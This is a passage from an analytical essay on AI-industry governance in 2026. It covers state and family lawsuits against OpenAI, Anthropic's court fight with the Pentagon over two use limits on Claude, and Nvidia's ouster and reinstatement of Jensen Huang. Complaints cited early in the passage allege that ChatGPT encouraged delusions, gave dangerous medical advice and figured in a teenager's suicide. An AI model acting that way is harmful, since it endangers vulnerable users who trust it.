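The investigation is weaker evidence that regulators are independent of politics. It began in summer 2026, when the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court, and an agency can also target a company because its leader has displeased the president. But the FTC also pursued OpenAI, whose chief executive had been a guest at the White House.

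States have their own reasons to act and do not depend on the president's goodwill. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press. They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Some of their complaints describe the chatbot encouraging delusions or giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users, and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. An attorney general who sues an unpopular company may also gain votes, which is one reason low public trust can strengthen oversight.

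Some families have sued executives personally. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and Altman. They alleged that Altman had rushed a model to market despite safety concerns. A mother in Florida had earlier sued the chatbot company Character.AI and its founders.

A famous executive is an obvious defendant, but the claim is no easier to prove. In 2024 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who later presided over Musk's case against OpenAI, dismissed claims that Zuckerberg was personally liable for harm to young users of Meta's platforms. She ruled that running the company did not make him liable without evidence that he took part in the alleged wrong. That standard is much harder to meet than the one applied to John Park under food and drug law.

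A regulator can also bind an executive personally through a settlement. In 2023 the FTC finalised an order against the alcohol delivery company Drizly over poor data security. The order required the chief executive, James Cory Rellas, to set up a security programme at certain companies he might run in future. An order like that would be more useful against a famous executive than a fine on the company, because it would still apply after the executive left.

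### Anthropic's two limits

In these cases, officials tried to restrain a company that wanted more freedom. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, however, the company's chief executive defended a limit that the government wanted to remove.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Their contracts allowed some uses that ordinary customers' contracts did not, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon had not treated the limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret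 clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to give up those two. Amodei defended them over three months of emails with Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's research. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

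Amodei made the disagreement public too. In January 2026 he published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against such uses, and in February he discussed them with the New York Times. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told him that other suppliers had never raised these concerns and that no company would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from the government and its contractors, or might use an emergency law to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

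The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. Altman said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force.

### Two courts, two answers

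Anthropic brought two cases because the government had relied on two statutes. Only the Defense Department can use the first, which covered Hegseth's original action. The second has its own appeal route, through the federal appeals court in Washington. According to Lawfare, the government argued that it distrusted Anthropic and feared hidden restrictions in its products that could endanger soldiers and civilians.

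Judge Rita Lin rejected that argument. In March the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) temporarily blocked the measures, finding among other things that the Pentagon had ignored safeguards that Congress had written, such as a duty to consider less intrusive steps first. In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then officials had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any comparable model, which left "trust" as their only argument specific to Anthropic. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after labelling it a danger, and had earlier considered declaring it essential to national security.

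The appeals court in Washington, however, declined in April to suspend the other label, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the label, with one judge dissenting, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic remained shut out of military contracts even though it had won a ruling that the government had punished it for speaking, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

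### Whether the limits depended on Amodei

A public promise can hold a leader to a position by making it harder to back down. Once Amodei had said publicly that these uses were unacceptable, accepting them would have damaged his credibility with his staff, his customers and the other founders. A chief executive who had negotiated only in private could have signed and said nothing. The threat against Anthropic also extended to every defence contractor, so the company stood to lose far more than the $200 million agreement. Its refusal is therefore good evidence that the commitment was real.

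The limits had been in the contracts from the start, before Amodei's essay, and Anthropic told the court that removing them would contradict its founding purpose. Colleagues who shared that view might well have kept them under a different leader. But it was Amodei who argued for them, and no law or outside body required Anthropic to keep them. The company had already dropped other restrictions when the Pentagon asked, and a successor who thought the remaining two were mistaken could have dropped them too.

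Public popularity played little part, since half of Americans still did not know who Amodei was two months after the dispute became front-page news. Anthropic was better regarded, ranking 15th in a May 2026 survey of the reputations of 100 highly visible companies (Axios, 2026). People can evidently form a good opinion of a company without knowing who runs it, which may give the company's commitments some support that does not depend on one leader.

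Hegseth's objection was serious, whatever his motives. Elected governments are supposed to decide how a country's armed forces fight, and an unelected executive who could forbid a lawful operation would weaken that oversight. Amodei agreed that military decisions belonged to the government, but said Anthropic could decline to sell a product for uses it thought unsafe. Lin's ruling fits this distinction, because she found that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic for its views.

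Amodei's commitment therefore protected the public only as far as the Pentagon needed Claude. One court defended Anthropic's right to criticise the government, but neither court wrote the two limits into law. If another supplier agreed to unrestricted use, the Pentagon could use that supplier's model in any way existing law allowed. Only Congress could set limits that bound every supplier and stayed in force when chief executives changed.

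## Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia and reinstatement, November 2026

In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, which supplies more than 80% of AI chips. President Trump worked to get him his job back. Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate him eleven days after the company announced his resignation. In its dispute with Anthropic, by contrast, the American government punished a company whose chief executive had defied it.

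Nvidia has a single class of shares, and Huang owned less than 4% of them in 2025, so he did not have the votes to force this outcome. Unlike Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, he could not replace directors who opposed him, which makes the influence of his reputation easier to separate from that of voting control.

### A board without a chair

Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and ran it for 33 years. *'Stay, with less'* (Lin, 2026) describes a board that had no chair just before Huang left. Huang and the lead independent director, Stephen Neal, set the agenda for meetings, and management prepared the information that directors received. Neal could call the independent directors together without Huang. Nvidia created the post of chief compliance officer only after the crisis.

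Three of the 11 directors, including Huang, had served since 1993, and another had joined in 1997. A fifth, Mark Stevens, had also joined in 1993 and had been away for only two years. Nvidia classed everyone except Huang as independent, but long service and great wealth could have made these directors slow to question him. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management scholar at Santa Clara University, went further, telling Lin that people who had worked with one chief executive for so long, and had become billionaires through his company, could not possibly act as outsiders. That was too strong, since the same directors accepted Huang's resignation within days.

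The directors also had no obvious replacement. Nvidia had few layers of management, with dozens of people reporting directly to Huang, and had never publicly named a successor. Pozner argued that this structure had kept potential successors from emerging. If so, Nvidia depended on Huang partly because of his ability, and partly because of how he had organised the company and the board's failure to plan for his departure.

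### Warnings in the year before

The crisis began with one of Nvidia's customers. Sonnenfeld and Tian recount that in October 2025 the New York Times reported on Megaspeed, a little-known Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips. Some suspected it of helping China evade American export controls. Nvidia said a review had found no evidence that anyone had diverted its chips. In May 2026 Culper Research, a short seller, alleged "uncomfortably close ties" between Jensen Huang and Megaspeed's head, Alice Huang. In late October the Times reported that American intelligence believed she was a Chinese asset. Jensen Huang called his dealings with Megaspeed normal.

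No court has tested these allegations. Whether or not they are true, the directors needed to know how Nvidia had cleared Megaspeed. Sonnenfeld and Tian ask who carried out the review, whether that person reported to independent directors or to management, and whether any director knew of any personal relationship between Huang and a Megaspeed executive. If managers who answered to Huang reviewed Megaspeed and reported only to him, the board had no independent information on a risk central to the business. Lawyers could argue that this breached the directors' Caremark duty to monitor the company, but they would have to prove bad faith.

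The directors had some reason to discount a short seller's report, but they could easily have asked a few questions. Sonnenfeld and Tian are not hostile to Huang. They call him a "visionary genius", and he contributed to a forthcoming book that Sonnenfeld co-wrote.

### Confidence, resignation, refusal and return

On 8 November Huang told Nvidia's staff that he had been unfaithful to his wife, in an email the company published as *A Message to Our Company*. The same day, Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation into reports that he had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort. It also said it had confidence in him and no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets. Declaring that confidence before the investigation had begun made it more awkward for the board's own investigators to find fault with him. Two days later the independent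 directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz.

On 12 November Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, without saying why. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. Harvey Jones, a director since 1993 and a former head of the chip-design software company Synopsys, became Nvidia's first chair.

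On the morning of 17 November, Huang wrote on X that he had made "serious mistakes" in his personal life and would be honoured to return if the board thought it best. That afternoon, at the start of Nvidia's quarterly results call, Jones said the board had unanimously accepted the resignation and "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". He gave a reason for the first time, citing personal behaviour that broke the company's code of conduct. He added that the board had "acted deliberately" and had hired a search firm, according to The Hitavada's *Hours after Huang offers to return, Nvidia chair says no plan* (2026).

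Jones also refused to take questions about the resignation. Hanson noted in *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback* that eight analysts asked questions for about 20 minutes and none mentioned Huang by name.

On 23 November Nvidia announced that the directors had unanimously reinstated Huang as president, chief executive and director. The investigation had not finished.

### The board's changing reasons

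The board gave two reasons for bringing Huang back. After several meetings with him, the directors were satisfied about his candour and ability to lead. After hearing from senior government officials, they were confident that his return posed no risk to national security.

Neither reason directly addresses Jones's explanation for Huang's departure. The board did not say that Huang had followed the code of conduct after all, or that his breach was less serious than it had thought. It had not cited security as its objection to him, and on 8 November it had said it knew of no security problem.

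The directors may have had a consistent view that they never fully explained. They may have worried privately about security, or suspected that Huang had misled them, and then decided they could forgive his personal conduct once officials reassured them. If so, Jones left out their main concern on 17 November. If their main concern was the code of conduct, the statement of 23 November did not explain why they set it aside. Either way, neither shareholders nor employees, who have to follow the same code, got a full explanation.

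Officials could well have known more about a foreign intelligence operation than Kim's team did. But their assurance was a weak substitute for an independent finding, because the president they worked for was publicly campaigning for Huang.

### Trump, the technology founders and the petition

Trump's administration was divided at first. On 15 November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called for a clear-out at Nvidia, and the next day Trump supported Huang's return, according to *Nvidia rejects Jensen Huang's offer to return as CEO* (Condon and Chan, 2026). Trump said again on 22 November that he wanted Huang back. After the board's announcement, he told CNBC that he had spoken to the directors: "And I convinced them. I made the deal."

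Trump had an obvious motive to exaggerate his part, and Nvidia confirmed only that it had received "input" from senior officials. But the directors had commercial reasons to listen to him. Nvidia needs the government's permission to sell advanced chips in China, which Trump had granted for one powerful model, the H200, in December 2025. A director who doubted Huang might still have thought it unwise to refuse the president.

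*Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (Hong, 2026) quotes the White House communications director, Steven Cheung, as saying, "We have to protect our geniuses." Cheung did not argue that Huang had followed the company's rules. His appeal to Huang's genius is close to Weber's idea of charismatic authority.

Many technology founders, including Elon Musk, also wanted him back. Nolan reported that Paul Graham, who founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that everyone in technology thought the board had made a huge mistake except the board, whose members were "not in tech". Graham was wrong about Jones, who had run a technology company, and he exaggerated in claiming that everyone agreed.

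Staff and investors petitioned for Huang's return as well, and Huang wrote of an "outpouring" of support from employees, investors, partners and customers. His account is poor evidence of how widespread that support was, because he was asking for his job back. A petition also puts less pressure on a board than the OpenAI staff's threat to leave did.

The timing helps a little in judging these pressures. Jones turned Huang down a day after Trump backed him, so Trump's public support was not enough by itself. Over the next three trading days, Nvidia lost roughly another sixth of its market value. Trump's private conversations and the meetings at which Huang satisfied the directors may have taken place in the same period. Steve Sosnick, a strategist at Interactive Brokers, told Reuters it would be "impossible to know" how far the administration and shareholders had each intervened. That seems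 right unless the directors have to testify or release their minutes.

The falling price also cost the directors money. A director with $1 billion of Nvidia shares at the close on 11 November had about $723 million by 20 November. This gave the directors a strong personal reason to want the fall to stop, though it did not put their interests in conflict with those of other shareholders, who were losing money at the same rate.

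### What the share price measured

Accounts of how far Nvidia's shares fell on the morning of 12 November range from 12% to 16%, or about $500 billion to $670 billion in market value, because they describe different moments. AFP's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026) gives 13%, and Patel's *Nvidia shows what happens when a board forgets its job* (2026) gives 16%. The shares recovered most of that loss by the end of the day, closing at $166.19, down 4.3%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026).

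Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Soars 1,471 Points as Huang Returns to Nvidia* puts the gain on 23 November at $954 billion, which implies that Nvidia had about 24.1 billion shares. The table uses that share count to convert the other closing moves into dollars. It also gives the moves of two other chipmakers, AMD and Broadcom.

| Date | News about Nvidia | Nvidia's shares | Change in value | AMD and Broadcom |
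|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Huang's resignation | −4.3% | −$180 billion | +5.9% and +5.5% |
| 16 November | A report that the board was not considering his return | −4.1% | −$160 billion | −5.6% and −3.9% |
| 20 November | Reports that the SEC was examining its accounting | −14.0% | −$490 billion | Both down more than 10% |
| 23 November | Huang's return | +31.5% | +$954 billion | +6.9% and +3.0% |

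Nvidia's shares lost 12.75% in the first week, the five trading days to 13 November, while the main market indexes rose, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026). But some of that loss came before Huang resigned. On 9 November, the first trading day after the board opened its investigation, the shares fell 4.3%, a loss of about $190 billion in market value. Investors that day were reacting to a scandal that might bring lawsuits and tighter export controls.

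The next week, investors sold AI shares of all kinds. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026) reported falls at every major chipmaker on 16 November, and traders also expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. Nvidia's worst day was 20 November, when Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) linked its fall to the reports about the SEC. By then some investors were asking whether enthusiasm for AI had peaked, a doubt that could have arisen even if Huang had stayed in his job.

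A rough event study can adjust for market movements by assuming that Nvidia's shares normally move twice as far as the S&P 500. The S&P 500 rose 4.7% on 23 November, so Nvidia should have risen about 9.5%. It rose 31.5%, an abnormal gain of 22%, or about $670 billion. On the same assumption, the abnormal loss on 12 November was 3.6%, or about $150 billion. If both numbers measured Huang's value to Nvidia, they should be about the same.

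The gap probably has several causes. Some investors may have expected Huang to resign before he did, and some may have expected him to come back. His return also came with the government's assurance about security, which made harsh penalties or new export limits seem less likely. That news would have raised the share price under any chief executive. Part of the rise may also have been a rebound from the panic of 20 November. Singh's *Jensen Huang is Back* notes that technology shares were already recovering before Nvidia's announcement.

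Mark Hackett, a strategist at the financial company Nationwide, told Kiplinger that the shares were moving on "emotion, not fundamentals". He said Nvidia had lost $2.7 trillion in six weeks. About half of the loss came before the board opened its investigation.

Some investors did think Huang was very hard to replace. The brokerage Oppenheimer lowered its rating on Nvidia when he resigned and restored it when he returned, though it described the business as fundamentally strong throughout. Singh reports that its analysts cited the change of chief executive both times.

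Even a misleading share price can influence a board. If investors credit a leader with 22% of a company's value, Hamdani and Kastiel's theory implies that a board loyal to shareholders would tolerate misconduct that cost almost that much. For Nvidia, that would have been about $670 billion, more than almost any corporate scandal has cost. Directors who believed the jump on 23 November accurately measured Huang's value would have hardly any reason to dismiss him again.

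### Whether Nvidia needed Huang

Sonnenfeld and Tian returned to the subject with Henriques on 17 November. In *Nvidia's tutorial on genuine good governance* (2026), they argued that the quarterly results proved "once and for all" that Nvidia did not need Huang. Revenue had risen 103% from a year earlier to $115.8 billion, and Kress forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, about $5 billion more than analysts expected.

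The results could not prove that Nvidia could cope without Huang, because the quarter ended on 25 October, while he was still chief executive. The forecast was somewhat better evidence, though many customers would have placed their orders while he was in charge. The most important test of a chip company's chief executive is whether its next designs beat its competitors', and eleven days was far too short to find that out. Nobody yet knows how Nvidia would have done under someone else, including the investors who feared the worst.

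The article also criticised other governance experts. One had blamed dual-class shares, which Nvidia does not have. Another had recommended an independent chair, although Nvidia already had a lead independent director. Sonnenfeld and colleagues blamed the failure on Huang's poor judgement and the directors' character and habits, and thought changes to the board's structure would do little. They also wrote that Jones had definitively ruled out Huang's return. They were wrong about that, but the reversal happened under the board's first chair, which supports their doubts about structural changes.

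### New posts, and a leader with no new limits

Nvidia had more formal checks after the crisis than before it. Jones remained chair after Huang returned. On 17 November the board set up a permanent National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee, chaired by Suzanne Nora Johnson, with Stephen Neal and John Dabiri as members. The committee must meet at least quarterly, partly without management, and can hire its own outside experts. On 23 November Nvidia said it would recruit its first chief compliance officer, who will report to the board's governance committee.

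The most useful change may be that Nvidia's national security and trade compliance teams now report directly to the new committee. If these teams had doubts about a customer like Megaspeed, they could tell directors without first persuading the chief executive. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board could learn more without much extra work, so it would have less reason to approve whatever management proposed.

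The new checks have weaknesses too. The teams still report on daily operations to the chief executive, who is again Huang. Neal was already the lead independent director when the warnings about Megaspeed appeared, and Jones had served on the board with Huang since 1993. Nvidia announced no new limits on Huang himself, such as a deputy with clear authority or a succession plan. Jason Schloetzer, an accounting scholar at Georgetown University, had suggested both to Lin before the resignation, when he expected the board to keep Huang under closer supervision.

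The board also reinstated Huang before it had the findings of its own investigation. If Kim's team finds serious misconduct, the directors will have to either ignore the findings or remove Huang again, knowing what happened to the share price the first time. They could have kept Kress in charge until the investigation ended. That would have meant more weeks of uncertainty and perhaps further losses, but they would have had the findings before deciding whether to bring him back. Jeremy Roberts, a researcher at the advisory firm Info-Tech, asked in a statement quoted by Hong what would happen if Huang had not disclosed everything.

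The new committee has probably strengthened oversight of Nvidia's exports, because it can question a doubtful sale. But the board's authority over Huang has weakened, because he now knows that the directors reversed their most serious decision about him in less than two weeks. Publishing the investigation's findings would help restore that authority by letting outsiders judge whether the directors had good reason to trust him again.

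### Critical investors and the Senate

Not all investors welcomed Huang's return. Patel runs SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds that hold more than $250 billion. She argued that the board had a basic duty to plan for succession and manage key-person risk, but had given in to Trump instead. She took the jump in the share price as proof that Huang had dazzled investors, since she thought Nvidia's prospects had not changed. But investors disagreed about whether his return improved those prospects. Her point about succession is stronger, because a board with a credible successor ready would have had less to fear from Huang's departure, whether he was a genius or not.

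The investor who sued the directors on 4 December may force them to explain themselves. Sonnenfeld and Tian point out that shareholders can seek a board's minutes, which should show whether the directors ever discussed Megaspeed. The decision to bring Huang back would be harder to challenge, because the business judgement rule would normally protect it.

Huang's return did not end the official inquiries either. Hong lists investigations by the SEC, the FBI, California's attorney general and congressional committees. On 9 November, Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren and Republican senator Jim Banks had jointly demanded answers from Nvidia and tighter controls on advanced chips for China.

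On 3 December Huang testified under oath to the Senate Banking Committee at a hearing on export controls. Fortune reported an accusation that he treated highly sensitive chips with less care than a packaged peanut butter sandwich. Trump had called Huang a "national treasure" ten days earlier, yet a committee led by Trump's party questioned him in public. The hearing could not by itself remove him or change the law, but it concerned whether Nvidia's chips reach people who should not have them. That danger matters to the public even when it does not lower the share price, so Nvidia's directors had less reason to press him on it than on anything that cost shareholders money.

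### Nvidia and OpenAI compared

Both Nvidia and OpenAI lost an admired leader and took him back within two weeks, but the circumstances differed in many ways.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the leader left | The board dismissed him | He resigned, and the board accepted |
| Reason given | Lack of candour, without examples | None at first, then the code of conduct |
| Time away | Four days | Eleven days |
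| Interim leaders | Two, the first of whom wanted Altman back | One, who stayed until Huang returned |
| Whose interests the board served | The public's, under the nonprofit's mission | Shareholders' |
| Main sources of pressure | Staff, investors and Microsoft | Investors, technology founders and the president |
| The leader's board seat | Returned after almost four months | Returned at once |
| What happened to the directors | Three of the four who dismissed Altman left | The chair stayed |
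| Investigation | Began after his return | Began before his resignation and continued after his return |

Nvidia's directors reinstated Huang even though they were in a stronger position than OpenAI's directors had been. Kress did not undermine them, the company had just reported record revenue, and no other company had offered to hire its whole staff. Their reversal makes it harder to blame the outcome at OpenAI mainly on its directors' inexperience and poor preparation. But Nvidia's board had no successor ready and waited five days to give a reason for Huang's departure, so the case does not show what a well-prepared board could do.

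The directors' personal wealth cannot explain both reversals, because OpenAI's independent directors owned no shares in the company, while some of Nvidia's had fortunes in its stock. In both cases, other people who stood to lose a great deal of money pressed the board hard. A board may therefore be unable to withstand this pressure even when its own members have no financial stake.

The two boards that backed down also had different duties. OpenAI's board went against its purpose by giving in to people with money at stake. Nvidia's directors owed their duties to the company and its shareholders, who had lost more than $1 trillion since 11 November, so the directors could reasonably argue that they were doing their job by bringing Huang back. If they were, their decision was a failure of oversight mainly from the standpoint of people outside the company, who need someone to enforce export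 rules whatever investors want.

Voting control played no part at Nvidia, so belief in the leader is a likelier explanation there than at Theranos or WeWork. Its effect still cannot be fully separated from the effects of money and presidential power. Trump's support probably came partly from Huang's reputation, since Trump described Huang as vital to the American economy.

The general public had little influence on the outcome, since Huang returned even though more Americans thought it was a bad idea than a good one. The people whose trust in him mattered were investors, who could sell Nvidia's shares, and government officials, who could decide where it was allowed to sell its chips.
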